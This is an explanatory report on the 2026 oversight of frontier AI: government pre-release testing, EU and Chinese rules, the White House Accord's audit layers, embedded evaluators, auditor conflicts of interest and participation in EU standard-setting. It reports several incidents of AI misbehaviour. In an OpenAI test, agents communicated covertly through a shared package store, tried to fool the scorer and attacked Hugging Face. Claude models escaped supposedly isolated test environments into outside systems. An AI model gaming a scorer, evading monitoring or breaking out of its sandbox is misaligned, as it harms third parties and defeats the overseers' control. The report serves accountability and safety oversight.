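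UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, has usually examined leading models before their release. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a *Politico* report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

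A senior US official defended it to *Politico*, saying "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If the official was right, American testing had become routine enough to have an order of precedence, even though the framework was unpublished and the reviews were voluntary.

The reports describe a request rather than a legal order, so the pressure was informal. Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably have refused, but both had recently seen the administration restrict a model and needed its cooperation on future launches. Neither company confirmed the report to ITPro, which published Kelly's article.

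As a result, UK AISI would not get to test the new models, according to the reports that Kelly cites. It was also the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. When the schedule is tight, a rule about who tests first can have the same effect as banning later testers. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and American agencies use 25 of those days, the British testers have five days to run tests, report problems and persuade the developer to fix them.

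UK AISI works by agreement with developers. No British law requires them to hand over a frontier model before release or lets the institute block its release. The institute's influence comes from its expertise, which gives companies a reason to want its tests, and from the value of a favourable report.

The loss of access wasn't permanent, since UK AISI examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. That is more consistent with the queue the official described than with a complete ban. But one model doesn't show that access is secure, and Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

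The request makes some sense from the US government's point of view, because a model with dangerous hacking skills is sensitive and details can leak from each additional tester. The drawback is that fewer independent testers look for problems before launch. A second institute may use different methods and find a flaw that the first one missed. For a model sold in Britain, it may also be the only government tester accountable to the people who will use the model.

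### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can proceed in four steps:

1. It can require the developer to supply documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or to the source code.
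3. It can request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that refuses, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company that refuses the "request" in the third step risks a fine under the fourth. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that fine could be up to €600 million.

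The Act does not generally require approval before launch. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's threshold for training computation, or of knowing that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a powerful model during training, which gives officials time to ask questions but no right to hold the model back until they are satisfied with the answers.

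Before making a formal request, the AI Office can open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. Most informal pressure will probably come during this dialogue. A developer that wants to avoid a restriction can offer safeguards, and the Commission can make that offer binding. The Commerce Department also obtained commitments from Anthropic, but it did so after cutting off access and through letters that the public saw only in part.

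If the Commission, rather than the Commerce Department, had received the report of a Fable 5 jailbreak, it would have needed a ground for action under the AI Act. Before restricting the model, it would also have had to give its reasons and normally hear Anthropic's reply, although urgent cases allow a shorter procedure. A narrow jailbreak that found only minor flaws might well not have justified a restriction. But if the danger was real, attackers could have used the model while the procedure was under way.

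The EU's powers end at its borders. Anthropic could have blocked European customers by location and kept serving everyone else. The American order had a worldwide effect because it depended on nationality, which the company couldn't check. A recall would achieve even less for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### China's filing requirement

China comes closest to requiring permission before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements apply to most public chatbots.

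Providers normally wait for the regulator to accept a filing before they release a service, so the filing is more than a notification. Officials can ask for more information or changes in the meantime. The law requires providers to file and lets the regulator act against a service that breaks the rules. Requests during the examination are closer to informal pressure, and outsiders see little of them because the authorities publish lists of accepted services but not the changes they requested.

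The assessment deals mainly with what a service says to its users, so a model could do well on it and still be very good at breaking into computers. TC260, the standards committee for cybersecurity, published detailed requirements in 2024. In one test, the service should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought not to answer. In another, it should refuse no more than 5% of questions it ought to answer, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject. The risks to be tested include political content, discrimination and violations of privacy.

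The requirement also doesn't cover models that a company uses only in-house or offers only abroad. Because it concerns services, it is less clear whether it applies to a developer that only publishes a model's weights. Z.ai presented its two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights as its own safety decision, so the delay shows little about whether Chinese regulators would stop a model's release because of its hacking skills.

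## Who checks that developers meet the standards?

Most outside checks on AI developers come from private organisations that the developers invite. In September 2026, six American companies promised to have independent auditors examine their safety controls, but the agreement is voluntary and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. Some laws make audits mandatory, but the main duties start only in late 2027 or 2028.

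### Testing, auditing and certifying

A tester finds out what a model can do or tends to do. An auditor checks whether a developer's controls exist and work as claimed. A certifier decides whether a company or product meets a particular standard and, if so, issues a certificate. People often call all three kinds of work "independent evaluation", which makes it hard to know what anyone has checked.

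| | Testing a model | Auditing controls | Certifying conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The developer, government institutes such as CAISI, nonprofits, commercial evaluators | Internal teams, nonprofits, consultancies | Certification bodies, including those that national authorities approve under the EU's AI Act |
| Who pays | The developer, taxpayers or donors | The developer or donors | The company that wants the certificate |
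| Access | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off | Internal documents, systems and staff | Mainly documents and records |
| Can they publish? | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement, often with redactions | The certificate can be public, but the full findings usually aren't |

Suppose a developer runs a program that monitors its AI agents and raises an alarm when one tries to leave its test environment. A tester would measure how often the agents try to leave. An auditor would try to get an agent past the program. A certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 would check that the company had assessed the risk and had a process for managing it, so the company could earn its certificate even if the program missed half the escape attempts.

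METR tests models and audits developers' controls. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, according to METR's *Updates*. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, did the same with OpenAI's monitoring system. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities that testing the models alone would probably have missed.

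METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. Its funding comes from other sources, which committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of controls and audits, which Mondaq sets out in detail. On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on dates for these layers (CNA, 2026).

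| Layer | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
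| External auditor | To have an outsider assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Each layer is meant to catch what the one before it missed. If a monitoring program fails to notice that agents are secretly exchanging messages, the internal team should find the fault. If the team misses it, the auditor may find it, and the committee should make sure that managers fix it.

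This only works if the auditor examines the monitoring program closely. The Accord doesn't set test methods or define who counts as independent. It has no rules on auditors' qualifications or what they must report, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The government doesn't choose or approve the auditors, and the committee isn't required to delay a model if an auditor finds a serious problem.

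Two companies could both truthfully announce that an outside auditor had assessed them, even if one hired a firm to read its policies and interview managers for a week and the other let specialists attack its controls for three months.

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place. A contract signed in December may therefore fix the scope of the audit before there is a standard to audit against, although the auditor could use January to get to know the company. The milestones also call for internal standards, so two companies may give their auditors quite different standards to apply.

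Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the Biden-era voluntary commitments had included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the Accord lacks. But the Accord adds a board committee and a second check on the controls. Whether these additions make it stronger than the earlier commitments depends mostly on contracts that the public may never see.

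### Could the FTC enforce a broken promise?

The FTC is the federal agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that by making their commitments public, the companies may have given the agency a way to punish them for breaking those commitments. The FTC would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions.

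The promise to hire an auditor would be the easiest to enforce because it specifies an action and a date. If a company told customers in January that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it hadn't hired one, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case. A case about whether controls were "robust" would be much harder because nobody has defined the word. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed would arguably not have broken its promise.

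A company could also announce that it was leaving the Accord. Customers would then find it hard to claim that its later conduct had misled them, although the FTC might still challenge its earlier statements. Even if the FTC won a first case, the result would usually be an order for the company to change its conduct, with fines only if it broke that order.

The agency is already investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, so the head of the agency that would enforce the Accord also works with the administration that negotiated it. Cato worries most that officials would have wide latitude over whom to punish and how, because the Accord doesn't limit the government's role. For example, Cato asks whether a good audit would protect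 a company from legal action and whether the government might use export controls as a penalty.

A state can sue a developer without relying on the Accord. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can reveal internal documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

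### What laws require

In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A developer can abandon a voluntary audit when a launch is running late, but not a legally required one. Annual audits suit controls that change slowly, such as the rules on who can override an alarm. They can't replace tests of each new model, because the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", as David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press.

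Two California bills address who may act as a checker, which the Accord leaves open. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification without forcing them to. It could also have pushed them towards the most lenient certifier, unless the state removed certifiers that lowered their standards.

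AB 1405, as proposed, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help a developer's customers find out whether an auditor had a record of complaints, but not what a good audit includes.

The EU's AI Act has the most developed system of outside certification. Where the Act requires an outside assessment, as it does for some face-recognition systems, the provider must hire a "notified body", an assessor that a national authority has approved. The assessor examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and can ask for more tests or run its own. The assessor must be independent of the provider and can't act as its consultant.

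The provider still picks and pays the notified body, much as an American developer would under the Accord. But if the notified body refuses the certificate, the provider can't legally put the system on the EU market. The national authority can also withdraw its approval of a notified body that does poor work. These duties begin in December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and don't apply to general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra.

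### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of the outside evaluator METR had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

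METR also works with Anthropic's competitors, so the arrangement includes protection against leaks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator these rights. It is developing three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A critical report from the lowest tier might never appear, so readers of a favourable report need to know which tier the evaluator was in.

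Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get large teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

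OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work seems closer to technical support than to an audit.

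Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

The assessors have less access than an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they can speak to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it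 won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

The restriction on conversations matters because staff may know about a problem that isn't in any document. OpenAI also fired three employees in October. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

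OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. The company expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. The published terms support his conclusion, at least for this first phase.

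### What METR learned about the Hugging Face attack

The best public evidence on how outside checks perform comes from METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack and the conditions the investigators worked under.

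The attack began during ExploitGym, a test in which each agent had to break into a target program using a particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had an impossible task, because the flaw they had to use didn't allow a break-in. Within hours they worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success. But they wrongly believed the automated scorer would read their records and reject any code obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

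In July, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues instead found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. Hiding the solutions better wouldn't have removed that reason for breaking in, but removing the impossible tasks might have removed much of it.

The investigators got this far partly because OpenAI gave them more access over time. They were first due to stay for two days and had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

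OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI's own systems. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat and hadn't seen the company's own report on the incident before publication. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private report contained more than 100.

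The amount of material also limited the investigation. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' account of events. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied, but they couldn't rule it out.

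The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stood by their main conclusions.

METR has been willing to criticise a developer that gives it access. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. This would have been harder to judge from Anthropic's report alone. But METR could only publish its criticism, and Anthropic was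 free to keep the conclusion.

### When the test itself does damage

Evaluators can fail too. Anthropic ran some of its cybersecurity tests with Irregular, a commercial evaluator, in environments that were supposed to have no connection to the outside world. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models reached the open internet from such environments and then got into the real systems of outside organisations. METR has been investigating these incidents.

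Involving an outside evaluator evidently didn't ensure that the environment was sealed. An evaluator who is good at testing hacking skills may not be good at containing a model that has them, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular was a neutral judge of their joint work. Before such a test, someone from neither company should probably try to break out of the environment.

Detecting incidents after they happen is slow. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to identify four models that had reached the internet, according to TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. TNW notes that the legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it. A developer that never searches its records may therefore never have to report an incident.

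Evaluators also hold information that attackers want. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information. The more access developers give evaluators, the more damage a theft could do, so developers have a fair reason to restrict what information leaves the company.

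### When a developer picks and pays its auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits can replace it. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from checking a developer's controls and another $5 million from consulting for the same developer. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing this client from 10% to 50%, the report's expected cost to the firm would be $2.8 million a year (40% of $7 million). Without the consulting work, it would be $800,000 (40% of $2 million).

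Honest auditors don't fully solve the problem, because a developer can choose among them. If three firms use methods of different strictness, the developer can hire the one least likely to find a violation.

Financial audit has had the same conflict for a long time. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the main remedies for listed companies are now these:

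- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so managers don't choose who checks them.
- The auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits.
- The partner in charge must hand over after five years. In the EU, a company normally has to change its audit firm after ten.
- Members of the audit team generally have to wait a year before taking a senior finance job with the client.
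- A public oversight board inspects audit firms and can penalise them.

AI auditing has only some of these protections. Under the Accord, the board committee receives the auditor's reports but isn't required to choose the auditor. The committees have until the end of January to hold the meeting that the Accord envisages. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month earlier, so managers will probably choose the auditor at any company whose committee isn't active yet.

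The consulting rule would create a problem for Anthropic's own choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they do other significant business. Accenture's specialist AI unit, Faculty, leads the evaluation, but Accenture still has an interest in keeping a large partner happy.

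Rotation is harder to copy because so few organisations can do this work. METR does assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a rule that forced it to leave after a few years might replace an experienced team with a weaker one. Rotating individual assessors would lose less experience and still bring in people with no attachment to earlier conclusions. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments has sections on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the idea of limiting moves between assessors and developers is not new to the field.

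Anthropic has suggested that an industry-funded pool or a government-backed mechanism might eventually pay evaluators, as RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports. With a pool, no single developer could cut off an evaluator's income. Developers could still choose the most lenient evaluator, though, unless evaluators were assigned to them, for instance by a public body or by a lottery among qualified firms.

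But METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that money is only part of the problem. METR took no fee and still worried about being invited back, because it needed OpenAI's permission to see anything. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, as would a rule that makes the audit a condition of something the company needs. A listed company, for example, has to file audited accounts every year, so it can't do without an auditor. Under the Accord, by contrast, a developer could still release its next model if its auditor resigned in protest.

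## Who takes part in setting the rules, and who is left out?

In principle, anyone in Europe can help write an AI standard by joining a committee at a national standards institute. But the work takes years and the standards bodies don't pay for it, which favours companies that can assign staff to it. In the United States, the government has withheld its entire review framework for frontier models from the public. Most countries have no vote on the European standards that their exporters may want to follow.

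Most of the public evidence on who takes part is about seats, which are different from votes and influence. A seat lets someone attend meetings and propose wording, a vote helps decide whether the text passes, and influence means getting the text changed.

### How many of JTC 21's experts come from companies?

In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published a breakdown of 143 members of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the EU's AI standards. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet) reports that 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55% of the total. About 13 (9%) came from civil society and about 23 (16%) were academics.

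Microsoft and IBM each had four members on the committee, Google at least three and Amazon two. Together, these four American companies had at least as many members as all of European civil society.

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members, so the group could count only the people it had identified. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says there were more than 200 registered experts. The Commission had no official breakdown but acknowledged that industry was in the majority.

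If the committee had exactly 200 members, the campaigners missed 57 of them. The table shows the lowest and highest share each group could have had, depending on who those 57 were.

| Group | Members identified | Share if none of the other 57 belong to it | Share if all 57 belong to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and consultancies | 78 | 39% | 67.5% |
| Academia | 23 | 11.5% | 40% |
| Civil society | 13 | 6.5% | 35% |

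The count alone therefore doesn't prove that business had a majority. But the upper limit for civil society is unrealistic, because it assumes that all 57 missing experts came from campaign groups, unions and similar bodies. People who work for such organisations are probably easier to identify than a company engineer who never mentions the committee in public, so civil society's true share may well be near the lower limit.

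In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, which seems to contradict its earlier description of industry as the majority. The Commission relied on a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025, only two months after that earlier description.

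Both statements could be true if they classify consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with companies. If consultants could call themselves "independents" on the questionnaire, its result would roughly match the campaigners' own figures, in which only 54 of 143 members (38%) worked directly for companies. The campaigners also wanted consultants to disclose their clients, because a consultant may be independent or may be representing a client the other participants don't know about.

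The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave no response rate. If members from civil society were more willing than members from companies to answer a survey about inclusiveness, the survey would overstate civil society's share. The Commission still had no official statistics on affiliation in 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at the committee's November 2025 plenary. This confirms the committee's rough size but does not show who employs its members.

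### Routes to a seat and a vote

Only national standards institutes vote on a European standard. Others can take part in the drafting, but with weaker rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) describes how they can do so, as does *Ongoing and past projects*, a guide from ANEC, the European body that represents consumers in standard-setting.

| Route | Main condition | Seat in the drafting groups | Vote on the standard |
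|---|---|---|---|
| National delegation | Nomination by a national institute | Yes | Through the institute |
| EU-funded body, such as ANEC | Mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of EU countries | Yes | No, but it can give an opinion on adoption |
| Liaison organisation | Representatives in at least four member countries | Yes, mostly as an observer | No |
| Public comment | An account with a national institute | No | No |

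The conditions exclude most specialist groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, held a workshop for civil society groups, none of which met the condition for EU funding. Fewer than a quarter of the relevant groups it surveyed qualified as liaison organisations. Its interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, ForHumanity, which works on AI audits. The study's author had applied for liaison status on behalf of a student-led nonprofit in 2021 and been refused.

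The remaining route is through the national institutes, each of which has a "mirror committee" that follows JTC 21's work and forms the country's position. For example, a privacy group might join a mirror committee where 11 of the 20 members come from companies. The group could argue for a stricter rule on face recognition, but if the company members agreed with each other, the country's vote would probably follow their view. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, experts with corporate interests made up 50% of the national AI committee in the United Kingdom, 56% in France and 58% in the Netherlands.

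A member of the public can comment on a finished draft through a national institute, but the institute decides whether to pass the comment on.

### What participation costs

The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees estimated that a new standard takes two to five years to develop, and closer to five in a new field such as AI. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in JTC 21, estimated that each standard requires two to ten hours of work a month. The workload is highest when the committee goes through the comments on a draft and decides what to change, which is also when attendance matters most.

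A union following six drafts at that stage would need 60 hours a month, more than a third of a full-time job. Hiring an outside expert at an assumed rate of €80 an hour would cost it €57,600 a year, excluding travel. Plenary meetings take place in person in different cities, and some national institutes charge for a place on their committees.

Missing meetings also makes it harder to take part. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC said national institutes had disregarded contributions from consumer groups that had lost their good standing under the institutes' rules by missing meetings. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress found that someone who missed a single meeting could lose track of the proposal under discussion. She also called the jargon "a real barrier".

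The institute asked civil society representatives outside JTC 21 whether their organisations could spare the time. Most were certain that they couldn't, and the rest were unsure. The institute names its small number of interviewees and workshop participants as a major limitation. It also did the research before the AI Act became law, when fewer groups knew about the committee, but its description of the workload comes from people who were doing the work.

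Gornet (2025) interviewed members of JTC 21 for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, and found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find time and money, and many were frustrated. A headcount therefore understates the advantage of large companies, because four colleagues from one company can each follow a different working group and compare notes, while a union's only expert has to choose between meetings held at the same time.

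The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that the work needs detailed technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. Both points are fair, especially since a shortage of technical expertise has already delayed the standards. They justify having many company experts on the committee, but they don't explain why the public shouldn't know which companies those experts work for.

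### Money and help for underrepresented groups

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise have little presence in standard-setting. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the average yearly grants are €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million for its projects. These sums cover all of the organisations' work, from toys to machinery, so only part of the money goes to AI. The €57,600 in the example above would use about 16% of ETUC's grant.

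The four organisations haven't used their seats equally. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, whereas ECOS appears to follow the AI work without actively joining the technical discussions. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. That group produced EN 18286, the first standard the Commission cited under the AI Act.

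Other groups have joined without this funding, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. The Commission considers civil society much better represented in JTC 21 than in other work on product safety. This is probably right, but civil society may also be needed more in JTC 21, because people writing AI standards have to define unfair bias, which people writing standards for lifts usually don't.

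ETUC and Small Business Standards also proposed the task group on inclusiveness, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023. The group meets monthly under a chair from ETUC, and its members include a few industry representatives and the Commission. It helps produce a public newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and it ran the questionnaire on the committee's membership. It then proposed measures to make the work more inclusive, but these are on the same closed platform as the questionnaire results, so outsiders can't check whether JTC 21 adopted any.

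Private foundations have paid to fill some of the remaining gaps. ANEC used money from the European AI & Society Fund to assemble nine consumer experts from eight countries in April 2025 and train them to take part in JTC 21 and the national committees. It also received funding to develop a checklist for comparing draft standards with fundamental rights.

Training and grants can bring new participants onto a committee, but they help less when the committee speeds up its work. In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to hand its six most delayed drafts to a small group of "already-active experts", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This was a sensible way to save time because newcomers would have needed months to catch up. But the experts who were already active were those who had been able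 to afford to take part, and ANEC's nine experts had been trained only six months earlier.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In its July 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory asked for a list of the experts' employers and access to JTC 21's documents. It also wanted consultants to declare their clients and the committee to have a more balanced membership. It cited the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws, as a model.

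The European Ombudsman opened her inquiry that September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It contained 13 questions on the Commission's supervision of the work, its transparency and the range of interests involved. She also asked to inspect a list of the members' names and affiliations.

The Commission replied that it held no such list. The drafting platform shows which national institute appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC also says that members who tell outsiders what was said at a meeting must not reveal who said it or whom that person represents, unless this is in the official minutes or the person agrees.

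Such a rule may make an engineer more willing to admit that her company's product fails a test, since the remark can't appear in the press under her name. But the campaigners first asked for a list of members and their employers, which wouldn't reveal what anyone had said.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a strong objection to copying the rules in full, but a weaker one to requiring disclosure alone, because an expert from Google could state her employer and keep her seat. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how this would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

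In April 2026 the European Ombudsman acknowledged the Commission's efforts to make the committee more inclusive, but she focused on transparency and asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from private standards bodies. The Commission has at least one possible way to press for this. Its current request to JTC 21 requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they ensure that different interests are represented. When the Commission renews that request, which expires in February 2027, it could also ask them to publish affiliations, although the two organisations could decline.

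On 27 November 2026, 14 months after opening the inquiry, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more transparently. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply. The request came six weeks after the citation of EN 18286 took effect, but JTC 21 has yet to finish most of its other standards.

### Developers' access to the Code of Practice

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models was more open in some ways. Participants didn't need a national institute to nominate them, and the Commission published the drafts.

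Companies that provide general-purpose models could also attend separate workshops with the chairs. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that the workshops gave large developers privileged access, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings.

The Commission had announced the workshops at the start. It justified them by saying that the Code was mainly meant for the providers, and it promised the other participants minutes of the discussions.

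It makes sense to ask the companies that will carry out a rule whether it can work. A developer can explain, for example, that a test the chairs want would take three months, which an outsider may have no way of knowing. But the same meeting also lets the developer argue for a weaker rule with nobody there to contradict it. An outside evaluator might have pointed out that a shorter version of the test takes two weeks. With only the minutes to go on, the evaluator can reply only later and in writing, and only if the minutes are detailed enough to show what the developer claimed.

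The companies also had an advantage that didn't depend on the workshops, because the Code is voluntary and the Commission wanted the largest developers to sign it. A developer could threaten to stay out, as Meta eventually did, but a consumer group had nothing comparable to withhold.

### The secret American framework

The American review of frontier models began with much less outside participation. The White House wouldn't say who had seen its framework before officials briefed companies on it in August 2026.

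No smaller developer or open-source project is publicly known to have taken part in the work, though both have a stake in it. Before promising customers a launch date, a small company whose next model may be good at hacking needs to know how long a review would take. Open-weight developers need to know whether the exemption reported in August exists and what would end it. Security researchers, hospitals and power companies also have an interest in how the government helps choose the trusted partners that get early access.

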